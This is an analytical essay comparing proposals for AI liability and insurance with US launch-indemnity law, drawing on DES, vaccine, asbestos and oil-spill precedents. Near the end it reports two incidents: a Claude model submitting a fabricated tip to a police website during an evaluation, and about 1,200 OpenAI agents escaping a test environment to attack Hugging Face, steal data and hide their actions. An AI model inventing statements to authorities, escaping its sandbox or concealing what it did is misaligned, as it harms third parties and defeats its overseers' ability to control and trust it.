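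Harm from worse public information is even harder for a court to compensate. Weil, who favours strong liability for AI developers, thinks that using AI to spread misinformation or interfere with elections is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. In another of his examples, a developer publishes details of how it trained a model, which helps its competitors catch up, and the leading companies respond by moving faster and taking less care. He thinks holding the first developer liable for what follows would be neither appropriate nor feasible. Required insurance would not help the people affected, because an insurer pays only when someone has a valid claim.

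### Market-share liability

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proof when victims could not identify who had harmed them. The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell had developed a tumour and blamed DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Sindell could not find out which had made her mother's pills.

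The court allowed Sindell to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would owe a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. If Sindell won $1 million from three companies with 40, 30 and 20 percent of the market, they would owe $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000. The court later confirmed, in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), that a company owes only its own share, so she could not recover the remaining $100,000 from them.

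Dividing liability by market share was reasonable for DES because the companies all made it to the same formula. One company's pills were as dangerous as another's, so market share was a fair measure of how much harm each had probably caused. Courts have usually refused to apply the rule to products that vary in how dangerous they are.

AI models vary in how often they help with criminal requests. Suppose two developers each have half the market, but one developer's model helps nine times as often as the other's. Nobody can tell which model was used in an attack that did $100 million of damage. If a court divided the damages by market share, each developer would pay $50 million. If it divided them by how often the models help criminals, the careful developer would pay $10 million and the careless one $90 million. The second division is fairer and rewards safety, but the court would need test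 results for both models as they were at the time of the attack, and it would need to know how much criminals used each one. For an open model, there may be no sales figures and no record of who has a copy.

The closest equivalent to the DES cases would involve several companies that run identical copies of an open model for paying customers. If an attacker clearly used one of these services but nobody could tell which, a court could divide the damages according to how much each company's customers used the model.

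In *Sindell*, the plaintiff said she knew what had harmed her but not who had made it. The case does not help the rejected job applicants or the emergency patients' families, because they do not know whether the AI system harmed them, though they know who made it.

### No-fault payment for vaccine injuries

Congress dealt with some uncertainty about causes in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Lawsuits over side effects had driven several manufacturers out of the vaccine business, and officials feared shortages. The Act created a compensation programme that pays people without requiring them to show that a manufacturer did anything wrong.

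1. A tax on each dose pays for the programme. The rate is 75 cents for each disease that the vaccine prevents, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella adds $2.25 to the fund.
2. An injured person files a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer, in the US Court of Federal Claims.
3. A special master, a judicial officer who hears these cases, compares the injury with an official table. The table has long included anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of certain vaccines. If the injury and its timing match the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove otherwise. For other injuries, the claimant must prove that the vaccine was the cause.
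4. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is $250,000. A claimant who rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds.

The programme does not need to count events, because it pays each injury separately and has no tier that begins after a large accident. A similar fund could pay the victims of the boiler fires without anyone deciding whether the fires were one event or 10,000.

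The table of injuries would be the hardest part to copy. A vaccination has a date and a medical record, and the table includes injuries that tend to follow soon afterwards. Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot about their health each year, and one in 10,000 would have a medical emergency within a week anyway. If the law presumed that the chatbot had caused any emergency within a week, the fund would pay for 10,000 emergencies a year that AI did not cause. At an average of $250,000 each, the total would be $2.5 billion a year.

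The method would work better for an AI system that sets insulin doses. The device could record the time and size of each dose, and an overdose lowers blood sugar within hours. An official table could list dangerously low blood sugar within a fixed time of an excessive dose. Doctors could check both facts, and nobody would have to find out why the system chose that dose.

Someone would also have to pay for the fund. Tran doubts that governments should spend public money on private technological risks unless the technology clearly produces a public good, as vaccination does. Vaccinated people often protect others from infection, which gives the public a reason to keep vaccine manufacturers in business. Some uses of AI may have comparable benefits, but others, such as writing advertisements, do not.

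Congress could avoid much of this objection by charging developers, just as it taxes vaccines. If a chatbot with 500 million users caused 5,000 injuries a year and the fund paid $250,000 for each, the cost would be:

5,000 × $250,000 ÷ 500 million = $2.50 per user

A flat fee would fund compensation for victims but would not reward a developer for making its model safer. Congress could charge more to developers whose models caused more injuries, but officials would then have to trace each injury to a model. Vaccine manufacturers received protection from most lawsuits in return for the tax, and giving AI developers the same protection would weaken their incentive to make models safer, as a liability cap would.

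### Driverless cars

Among uses of AI, self-driving cars fit the one-event premise best. A crash has a time and a place, the car has an owner, and its sensors usually record what happened. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found that over many millions of miles its taxis had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but a record this long is still useful to insurers, who have nothing like it for frontier models. An injured pedestrian can still sue, even if the fleet prevents many more injuries than it causes. Unlike the rejected job applicants, the pedestrian can trace the harm to a particular car and the moment of the crash.

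Such claims rarely need a government tier, however. At the FAA's values, a crash with ten casualties would cost $37.5 million, well within $100 million of insurance. Ordinary car insurers already handle crashes one at a time.

The government might have to pay if one fault affected the whole fleet, so Congress would again have to define an event. If a faulty update made the cars misread construction closures and caused 40 crashes that cost $3 million each, the total would be $120 million. The government would owe $20 million if the crashes counted as one event and nothing if they counted as 40. Congress could settle this in advance by treating all crashes from the same software fault as one event. Investigators could probably apply that rule by comparing the cars' recordings and checking which software each car was running.

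## Harm that appears years later

After an orbital launch, a company usually has to keep its insurance for only about a month. After that, the government's promise to pay covers losses from the first dollar. These rules work tolerably for rockets because a failed rocket does most of its damage within minutes. But people may use an AI model for years, so if Congress copied these rules for AI, most of the harm would come after the insurance had ended, and taxpayers would pay for it from the first dollar.

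### Thirty days of insurance

Under section 440.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, insurance for an orbital launch must start when the licensed activity begins. It must last until work at the launch site is complete and thirty days have passed both since ignition and since the payload separated from the rocket, or should have separated. If a rocket lifts off on June 1 and releases its satellite on June 2, the company must stay insured until at least July 2.

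The FAA explained in 1998 how it chose this period. Early in the licensing programme, an Intelsat satellite failed to separate from the second stage of a Titan rocket, and officials expected both to fall back to Earth. They told the launch company it would have to extend its insurance if nothing had come down within thirty days. Both came down within three weeks, so nobody tested whether the agency could enforce the demand.

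When the FAA proposed to write this power into its rules, all three companies with launch licences objected that extended insurance would be difficult and costly, if not impossible, to buy. The FAA dropped the idea. It had also considered requiring insurance for as long as a stranded object remained a measurable danger, but that could have meant hundreds of years. The FAA settled on thirty days as a compromise with the insurance market, knowing that some damage could come later.

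The rule for vehicles returning from orbit is stricter. If a company abandons a reentry and the vehicle stays in orbit, the insurance must continue until the FAA decides that the remaining risk is small.

### The first-dollar rule

Once the insurance period ends, the government's tier starts at "the first dollar of loss" rather than at the top of the required insurance (eCFR, section 440.19(d)). The upper limit does not change, and Congress still has to provide the money.

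If a rocket stage fell on a house after four years in orbit and did $2 million of damage, the government would pay, provided the claim qualified. The insurer would have paid if the stage had fallen in the first month.

Harm that appears years after a launch might not qualify for coverage, because the damage must result from the licensed activity. The FAA wrote that it was unclear when a launch is too remote a cause of damage, and it chose to decide case by case. It excluded long-term environmental damage from both the insurance and the government's promise, partly because nobody could tie such damage to one launch. A town that found rocket fuel in its groundwater after 20 years of launches could only bring an ordinary lawsuit.

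### The same two rules for AI

If the thirty days began when a developer released a model, people used the model for three years, and the harm was spread evenly over that time, the insured share would be:

30 ÷ 1,095 ≈ 2.7 percent

The other 97 percent would have no required insurance below the layer the government promises to pay. The table assumes that insurance is $100 million, the government tier is $4.0 billion, and Congress pays everything the law allows.

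| Successful claims | Harm 20 days after release | Harm 400 days after release |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Insurer pays $80 million | Government pays $80 million |
| $1 billion | Insurer pays $100 million, government $900 million | Government pays $1 billion |
| $5 billion | Insurer pays $100 million, government $4.0 billion, developer owes $900 million | Government pays $4.0 billion, developer owes $1 billion |

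Because of the delay, taxpayers rather than a private company cover the layer that is cheapest to insure. The delay also weakens the incentive to look after old models, because the government would receive the savings from preventing most late accidents. The insurer would offer no discount for preventing accidents it did not cover.

A supporter could answer that the licensed activity should be running the model, not releasing it, so the insurance would last as long as the service did, plus thirty days. This works for a chatbot that the developer runs on its own computers, but not for an open model, because the developer's part may end on the day it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Congress could borrow the rule for abandoned reentries and require insurance until an official judged the risk small, but that might never be possible while strangers were still copying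 the model.

Private insurers may also be unwilling to sell such long cover. Tran sorts risks by complexity and by how long their effects take to unfold, and finds that private insurance has worked best for simple risks with quick effects. Nuclear accidents, whose effects unfold over long periods, often need government support as well as private insurance. Slow, diffuse harm such as environmental decline still exceeds what insurers can absorb.

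### Two kinds of liability policy

Insurers handle the gap between a mistake and a claim in two main ways. An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim claims decades later. A claims-made policy pays for claims that victims first make during the policy year, even if the mistake came earlier, though it usually excludes mistakes from before a stated date.

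Suppose a developer makes a mistake in 2027, the mistake injures someone in 2028, and the victim sues in 2031. The policy in force in 2028 pays if the insurance is event-based, or the one in force in 2031 if it is claims-made.

Claims-made policies suit insurers because insurers know soon after the year ends roughly what they will owe, but customers depend on being able to renew. If insurers added an AI exclusion in 2030, the developer in this example would have no claims-made cover for the lawsuit, but the event-based policy from 2028 would still pay. A business that stops buying claims-made insurance can buy tail cover, which lets it report later claims about earlier mistakes for a fixed number of years.

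Insurers usually sell cyber and professional liability cover on a claims-made basis, which covers only claims made while the policy is in force, and AI cover is likely to follow the same pattern. The standard conditions for launch insurance in section 440.13 do not specify whether a policy is claims-made or event-based, but the policy limit applies to each "occurrence", which suggests an event-based policy. Someone injured by debris on day ten could then sue two years later and still collect. A thirty-day claims-made policy would be nearly useless, since few victims could sue that quickly.

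### Asbestos

Manufacturers used asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre, in insulation and building materials for much of the twentieth century. Breathing the fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears 20 to 50 years later. By the time workers fell ill and sued, many of the event-based policies that might cover their claims were decades old.

Courts first had to decide which insurance policies applied. In *Keene Corp. v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court held that every policy in force between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of the disease could apply. If a worker first breathed asbestos dust in 1950 and fell ill in 1980, the manufacturer could turn to any insurer from those 30 years. An insurer that priced a policy in 1955 without considering asbestos could owe money 25 years later.

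The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had made asbestos claims in the United States by the end of 2002. Companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion, and victims received roughly 42 percent of that after legal and other costs. At least 73 companies had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, lost about £8 billion over five years around 1990, and old American asbestos and pollution claims were a major cause.

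Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the lawsuits it faced and those it expected. The trust it set up for victims began paying in 1988 and was soon short of money. It cut payments to 10 percent of each claim's value in 1995 and to 5 percent in 2001.

The history of asbestos offers evidence both for and against relying on private insurance to cover late harm from AI. Old event-based policies paid victims long after the exposure, sometimes when the manufacturer no longer could, so a private layer for late harm is possible. But insurers had not meant to cover so much late harm, and in the 1980s they began to exclude asbestos and most pollution from ordinary policies. Tracing the cause was also easier than it would be for many AI faults, because mesothelioma is rarely caused by anything other than asbestos.

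### Deadlines for suing

Victims of late harm may also run out of time to sue. State statutes of limitations commonly give an injured person two or three years. If that period began at exposure, nearly every asbestos victim would have been too late.

Courts and legislatures developed the discovery rule, under which the time limit for suing starts when the victim learns of the injury and its cause, or reasonably should have. In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a railway worker who had breathed silica dust for about 30 years, and held that his time to sue had not started until his lung disease appeared.

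The rule is harder to apply when a victim knows about the injury but not about the AI fault behind it. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour in 2028, the patient learns she has cancer in 2031, and the developer discloses a fault in the system in 2034. With a two-year deadline, she could sue until 2036 if the period began with the disclosure. If a court decided that she should have suspected in 2031 that the scan had been misread, the deadline would have passed in 2033, a year before the developer disclosed the fault.

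A statute of repose sets a final deadline for suing, even if the harm is discovered later. Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, for example, people generally cannot sue the manufacturer of a small aircraft over an accident that happens more than 18 years after the aircraft was delivered. A new part starts a new 18-year period for that part only. A similar law for AI could treat each update as a new part, so an update in 2030 would start a new period only for the faults it introduced.

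A statute of repose ends a company's liability after a fixed period, at no cost to taxpayers. Developers worried about lawsuits over very old models could ask Congress for one without asking for an indemnity. But the victims of any harm that appears after that period would bear the cost.

Sections 50914 and 50915 set no deadline for launch victims to bring claims. The Liability Convention normally gives a country one year to present its claim, starting when the damage occurs or when the country responsible is identified.

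### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late discovery can be a problem even when the developer itself runs the model. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

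Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, after 81 days. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

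Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact, and launch law would not have covered an incident without injury or property damage. But the dates show that a thirty-day period could be much too short. If the period had started with the tip on July 18, it would have ended on August 17, six weeks before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. An event-based policy could still have covered a loss from the tip, but a claims-made policy would have expired.

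Even an event-based policy would have been too short if the insurance period had started with the model's release. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, so the insurance would have ended about eight months before the tip.

Anthropic also took until August or later to identify a cybersecurity incident from January 2026, because its first search had missed some of the records. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A developer that has published an open model could not run such a search, because it has no transcripts of what strangers do with the model. It would probably learn about a fault only when someone reported it.

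### Old models and failed companies

AI models can stay in use long after better ones appear. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and seven years later people were still downloading it millions of times a month. Models inside machines may last even longer. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so a model that a carmaker installs in 2027 could still be in use in 2039.

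The developer may no longer exist when the harm appears. If it merges with another company, the combined company normally takes on its liabilities, and victims may have a richer defendant to sue. If it sells its models and equipment, the buyer can usually avoid taking on its liabilities, with exceptions for cases such as a sale that merely continues the same business under a new name.

AI companies have made deals that stop short of an acquisition. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection and paid to license its models. After such a deal, someone harmed by an older model may have a claim against a company that has lost most of its engineers and may have little future income.

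A developer's bankruptcy is even harder on people who have not yet been injured, because the court divides the developer's assets among existing creditors. In 1994 Congress allowed courts handling asbestos bankruptcies to set up trusts for future victims, with a representative to protect their interests. This was possible because it was clear that more workers would fall ill. But a court closing down an AI developer might have no reason to suspect a dangerous fault in one of the developer's models.

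### A model released in 2027

This example is invented, but each step is plausible. A developer with $100 million of insurance publishes an open model, and a water company later uses it in its control system.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The developer releases the model |
| March 31, 2027 | The thirty-day insurance period ends |
| 2031 | The developer becomes insolvent, and its lenders take what is left |
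| June 2033 | The control system adds too much of a chemical to the water and injures 2,000 people |
| 2034 | Investigators trace the accident to a fault in the original model, and the victims sue |

If the average claim is worth $300,000, the total is:

2,000 × $300,000 = $600 million

The victims are third parties with physical injuries, and they have sued within two years. A five-year statute of repose that began with the release would have ended their claims in March 2032, before the accident. Without such a statute, how much they could recover depends on the arrangement. The table excludes any claim against the water company.

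| Arrangement | Available to the victims |
|---|---|
| Launch rules, copied exactly | $600 million from the government, if Congress provides it |
| Event-based insurance every year until 2031 | Nothing, because the injuries happened in 2033 |
| Claims-made insurance every year until 2031 | Nothing, because the claims came in 2034 |
| Claims-made insurance, plus six years of tail cover for earlier mistakes | $100 million |
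| An industry fund that pays up to $1.5 billion per accident | $600 million |

The victims in this example would face several obstacles, even though the launch rules seem generous. The government pays only successful claims, and the victims might have trouble winning a judgment against a company that no longer exists. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, people can generally sue a corporation for only three years after it dissolves. After 2031, the developer would also have nobody left to send the required notice of large claims.

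Then Congress would have to vote. Americans would have elected three new Congresses between the model's release and the accident, and lawmakers might see little reason to honour a promise made to benefit a company that is now bankrupt. The government would also have no one to share the cost with.

Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to buy many years of insurance before release, while they still had money. Launch insurers usually charge 1 percent of the amount covered. If an insurer charged that rate every year, $100 million of coverage would cost $10 million over ten years. An AI insurer would probably charge more, because it could not easily predict how people would use the model in the tenth year.

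### Funds that an industry pays for in advance

A fund can pay for late harm even if the company that caused it no longer exists. Congress has created such funds for vaccine injuries and oil spills. The oil spill fund gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel of crude oil and imported petroleum products. It held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from a low of $485 million in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

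The fund pays to clean up spills and compensates people for certain losses, and the government can then recover the cost from the companies responsible. The Internal Revenue Code directs some of the recovered money back into the fund. Oil companies therefore remain liable, although the law limits what they owe in some cases. Oil spill law also covers lost profits, which launch law leaves out.

Congress has repeatedly let the tax lapse. Oil companies paid nothing into the fund from 1995 until 2006, or during 2019, and the IRS confirmed that the rate of 9 cents a barrel expired on December 31, 2025. But the money already collected stays in the fund, which earned $362 million in interest in fiscal year 2024, more than it had been spending each year. If Congress let a similar AI tax lapse in 2032, the victims of the 2033 water accident could still draw on what developers had already paid.

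The sums are realistic for AI. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue stayed at the $16.8 billion it reached in the third quarter of 2026, a 1 percent levy would raise about $670 million a year from that company alone. Four years of payments would total almost $2.7 billion, more than four times the cost of the water accident, and the money would be available even if Anthropic later failed.

Victims would still depend partly on Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that the oil fund can spend up to $150 million a year under permanent authority, and that Congress votes each year on any other spending. An AI fund with the same limit would need four years to pay the $600 million in claims unless Congress voted for more, but it could make the first payments without a new law.

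The oil fund is also too small to cover the largest accidents. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP and other companies paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, roughly seven times what the fund held in 2024. The fund may spend no more than $1.5 billion on one incident. The 2010 spill did not exhaust it because BP could pay directly. If a small AI developer caused a loss that large, a comparable fund would leave most of it unpaid.

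Congress would also have to decide which developers' models the fund covers. The IRS concluded in 2011 that crude oil from oil sands was exempt from the tax that finances the oil spill fund, yet that fund can pay to clean up spills of it. An AI fund could have the same gap if it compensated Americans for harm from a free foreign model whose developer had never paid the levy. American developers would object to paying for a competitor's faults, but if the fund excluded foreign models, a victim's compensation would depend on whether a water company had downloaded an American model or a foreign one.

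## Proposals for AI liability compared with launch law

None of the main proposals for AI liability copies launch law. The plans that would spread the cost of an AI catastrophe draw on nuclear law instead. Other proposals would shield developers from some lawsuits if they met certain conditions, and several bills from 2026 would make developers easier to sue. The choice of liability rules makes a large difference after a very costly accident. If an AI model caused a $20 billion power failure, a rich developer would pay $15.5 billion under launch-style rules, $3 billion under a nuclear-style pool and $19.5 billion under uncapped strict liability.

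### A capped scheme based on nuclear law

Trout's 2024 scheme applies to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or whether the event involved a biological weapon or critical infrastructure.

After such an event, the developer would be strictly liable. It could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the losses, but it would lose most other defences. Its liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the hospital or software company that had used the model. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require it to carry insurance. Government reinsurance or indemnity would cover risks that private insurers could not.

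One reason for compulsory insurance is that the developers that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful. Suppose two companies build equally risky models, and an accident with either would cost $10 billion. One company puts the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent and expects to pay $10 million on average, while the other puts it at 1 percent and expects to pay $100 million. The optimistic company will release its model sooner and grow faster. If an insurer charged both companies $50 million, the optimistic company would lose that advantage.

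Trout argues that a cap need not make developers less careful. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so Trout reasons that a cap set well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than ordinary liability does. Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would produce any more care, and expects it would only make developers do less. Trout also thinks AI's benefits to the public justify keeping premiums affordable.

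The reply works for a small developer, but it's harder to apply to Anthropic, which had $131 billion. A cap well above that would far exceed the low tens of billions of dollars that private insurers might be able to cover. If the cap were $200 billion and insurers covered $30 billion, the developer, its competitors or taxpayers would have to pay the other $170 billion. Insurers could cover all of a $30 billion cap, but they would then pay every claim up to the cap, and Anthropic would risk none of its own money. The scheme remains an academic proposal.

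### An industry mutual with a government backstop

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper by Trout and colleagues, outlines a way to pay for AI catastrophes in layers. Private companies would bear the first losses, and the government would cover the excess. The paper does not specify the size of each layer.

Much of the private money would come from a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that its customers own. Frontier model developers would in effect insure each other. They would also share safety practices and pay for research that no company wants to fund alone. The mutual could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive for the insurer and make up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market, so they would probably supply only a small part of the money.

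The nuclear industry offers some evidence that companies can police each other. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by electric utilities, requires its members to join an industry body that inspects plants. Trout's 2024 paper describes a case in which that body told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

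A mutual insurer for AI would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool, which covers 95 reactors. Three companies supply the models for most AI deployments, so each developer would have to carry a much larger share of any loss. Developers might also need an antitrust exemption to agree on shared safety rules. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, flatly rejected such an exemption at a hearing in September.

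The main objection to the government layer is again that developers would take more risks with taxpayers' money. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that this happened with the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy. They reply that people already expect the government to help after a disaster, and that promising help in advance at least lets the government set conditions. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

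The nuclear example doesn't help much here, because it presents the government as the third payer under the Price-Anderson Act, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a ceiling on liability. Launch law is a better example of government coverage above private insurance, although launch companies pay no premium for it.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight.

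1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses private certifiers.
2. A developer may choose to join a certifier, which checks the company against published safety and security standards and audits it regularly.
3. People harmed when someone else misuses the model cannot sue a certified developer.
4. The developer loses this protection if its own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
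5. A certifier can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the licence of a certifier that ignores violations.

Ball's exclusion for bad conduct is stricter than the one in launch law. An AI developer that was grossly negligent would lose its protection, whereas a launch company could still receive government money.

But the plan provides no money for victims. The Institute for Law & AI points out that people harmed by misuse may have nobody but the developer worth suing, because attackers often have little money. It also says courts may already treat a criminal's deliberate act as breaking the legal link to the developer. The certificate therefore protects developers mainly where courts might otherwise hold them liable, and there it takes away the victims' best chance of compensation.

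Critics also worry that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. Ball responds that the commission could shut a certifier down, which would put all its customers' protection in doubt. That threat should discourage obvious leniency, but the commission would have to spot a weak standard before an accident revealed it.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, had a similar structure. The attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. This protection was broader than Ball's because it did not depend on someone else's misuse. A victim could have lost a claim over a fault in the model because a private company had approved it. The bill did not become law in 2025.

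Besides proposing certification, Ball (2025) drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that would rely on transparency and strengthen the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It would also create a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of AI regulations.

### Immunity for developers that publish documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve their clients. A developer would be immune from lawsuits over a product's errors if it warned professionals about known failures and published certain documents, including a description of how the model performs and the instructions that govern its behaviour.

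The immunity would not protect a reckless developer. The bill would also preserve state-law claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use, according to a copy on congress.wiki.

Suppose a doctor relies on an AI system that misses a tumour, and the patient wins $3 million. If the doctor has $1 million of insurance, the patient must try to collect the other $2 million from the doctor personally. Without the Act, the patient might have collected it from the developer. Supporters can reply that the doctor chose the tool, knows the patient and is better placed to catch a mistake once the developer has disclosed the tool's weaknesses. This argument is reasonable for known weaknesses, but a doctor cannot catch a fault the developer has not found.

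Lummis's bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would protect developers after much larger accidents. It covers "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill was pending in spring 2026, when OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it.

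OpenAI argued that the Illinois bill would reduce serious risks and help avoid conflicting state rules. But California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, so many of them could qualify for the Illinois protection with documents they must already publish. Publishing a report also does not show that a model is safe. A launch company, by contrast, must satisfy the FAA before it flies, and it remains liable for an accident even then.

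### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would impose liability at almost the same level of damage at which the Illinois bill would remove it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

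- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The ARCH Act would apply to developers that had used more than about 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. It would add up deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months, which avoids some of the trouble with counting events. The victims of the 10,000 boiler fires, for example, would not have to show that the fires were one event. The threshold could still produce odd results. The families of 99 people killed by a model might have to prove negligence, but after one more death none of the families would have to.

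Frontier developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly and severally liable. Businesses that merely used the model would face no liability under the Act, though they could still be liable under other laws. Developers could not use contracts to make those businesses pay, or terms of service to force victims into arbitration or limit their claims. These rules are almost the opposite of the reciprocal waivers that launch companies and their customers must sign.

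A company that released an open model would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes that occurred within five years of the release. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. The five-year period would not cover the water accident in 2033, six years after the model's release.

The strongest argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is that victims cannot easily prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about a model's design and training. Launch law does not help with this problem.

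The bill's main weakness is that it doesn't make developers buy insurance or set money aside. A small developer could owe billions of dollars and pay almost nothing. Trout would add that insurance premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. The institute replies that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That is true of a company with enough money to lose, but strict liability doesn't compensate the victims of a company that has already failed. A state could fix part of the problem by requiring insurance up to a fixed amount, without capping liability.

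A companion model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the AI model's manufacturer unless someone else had changed the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. Distributors and deployers could also be liable.

Either model bill would have to pass a state legislature, and Congress could then override it. Roll Call (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan House draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. The Senate bill that Stan describes could have the same effect.

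### Bills on AI agents

An AI agent can carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. One incident in 2026 got a lot of attention in Congress. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The agents tried to steal data and hide what they had done.

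Ball's protection against misuse claims would not have helped OpenAI here, because no customer had misused the agents. Criminal charges might still have failed. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The terms differ for the two groups it covers:

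- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they had failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it.

Both could face criminal as well as civil liability. Most advanced coding agents can probably find and exploit some security flaws, so a developer could rarely deny knowing about the capability, and most cases would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. The existing hacking law also counts revenue lost during a service interruption as a loss, so the bill could cover some of the financial harm that launch law leaves out.

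Reports in early October conflicted on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Senator Josh Hawley compares AI agents to any other product, and argues that a company should pay if it recklessly designs an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. He had already introduced the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

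Other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worried more about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Launch companies raised a similar worry about foreign competitors. A stricter law would disadvantage American developers mainly if courts could enforce it only against them, and an American victim might indeed find it hard to collect from a Chinese developer.

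Ohm thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's rules against unfair practices could already provide some accountability. But Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from cyber incidents involving AI, and a right for victims to sue under the hacking law. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) also argues that existing law is not enough.

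Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft on AI liability on October 7. Its full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Its terms may change, since a discussion draft invites comments before a formal bill. If it keeps its focus on third parties, it would help roughly the group that launch law protects, but it would strengthen their claims rather than guarantee money to pay them.

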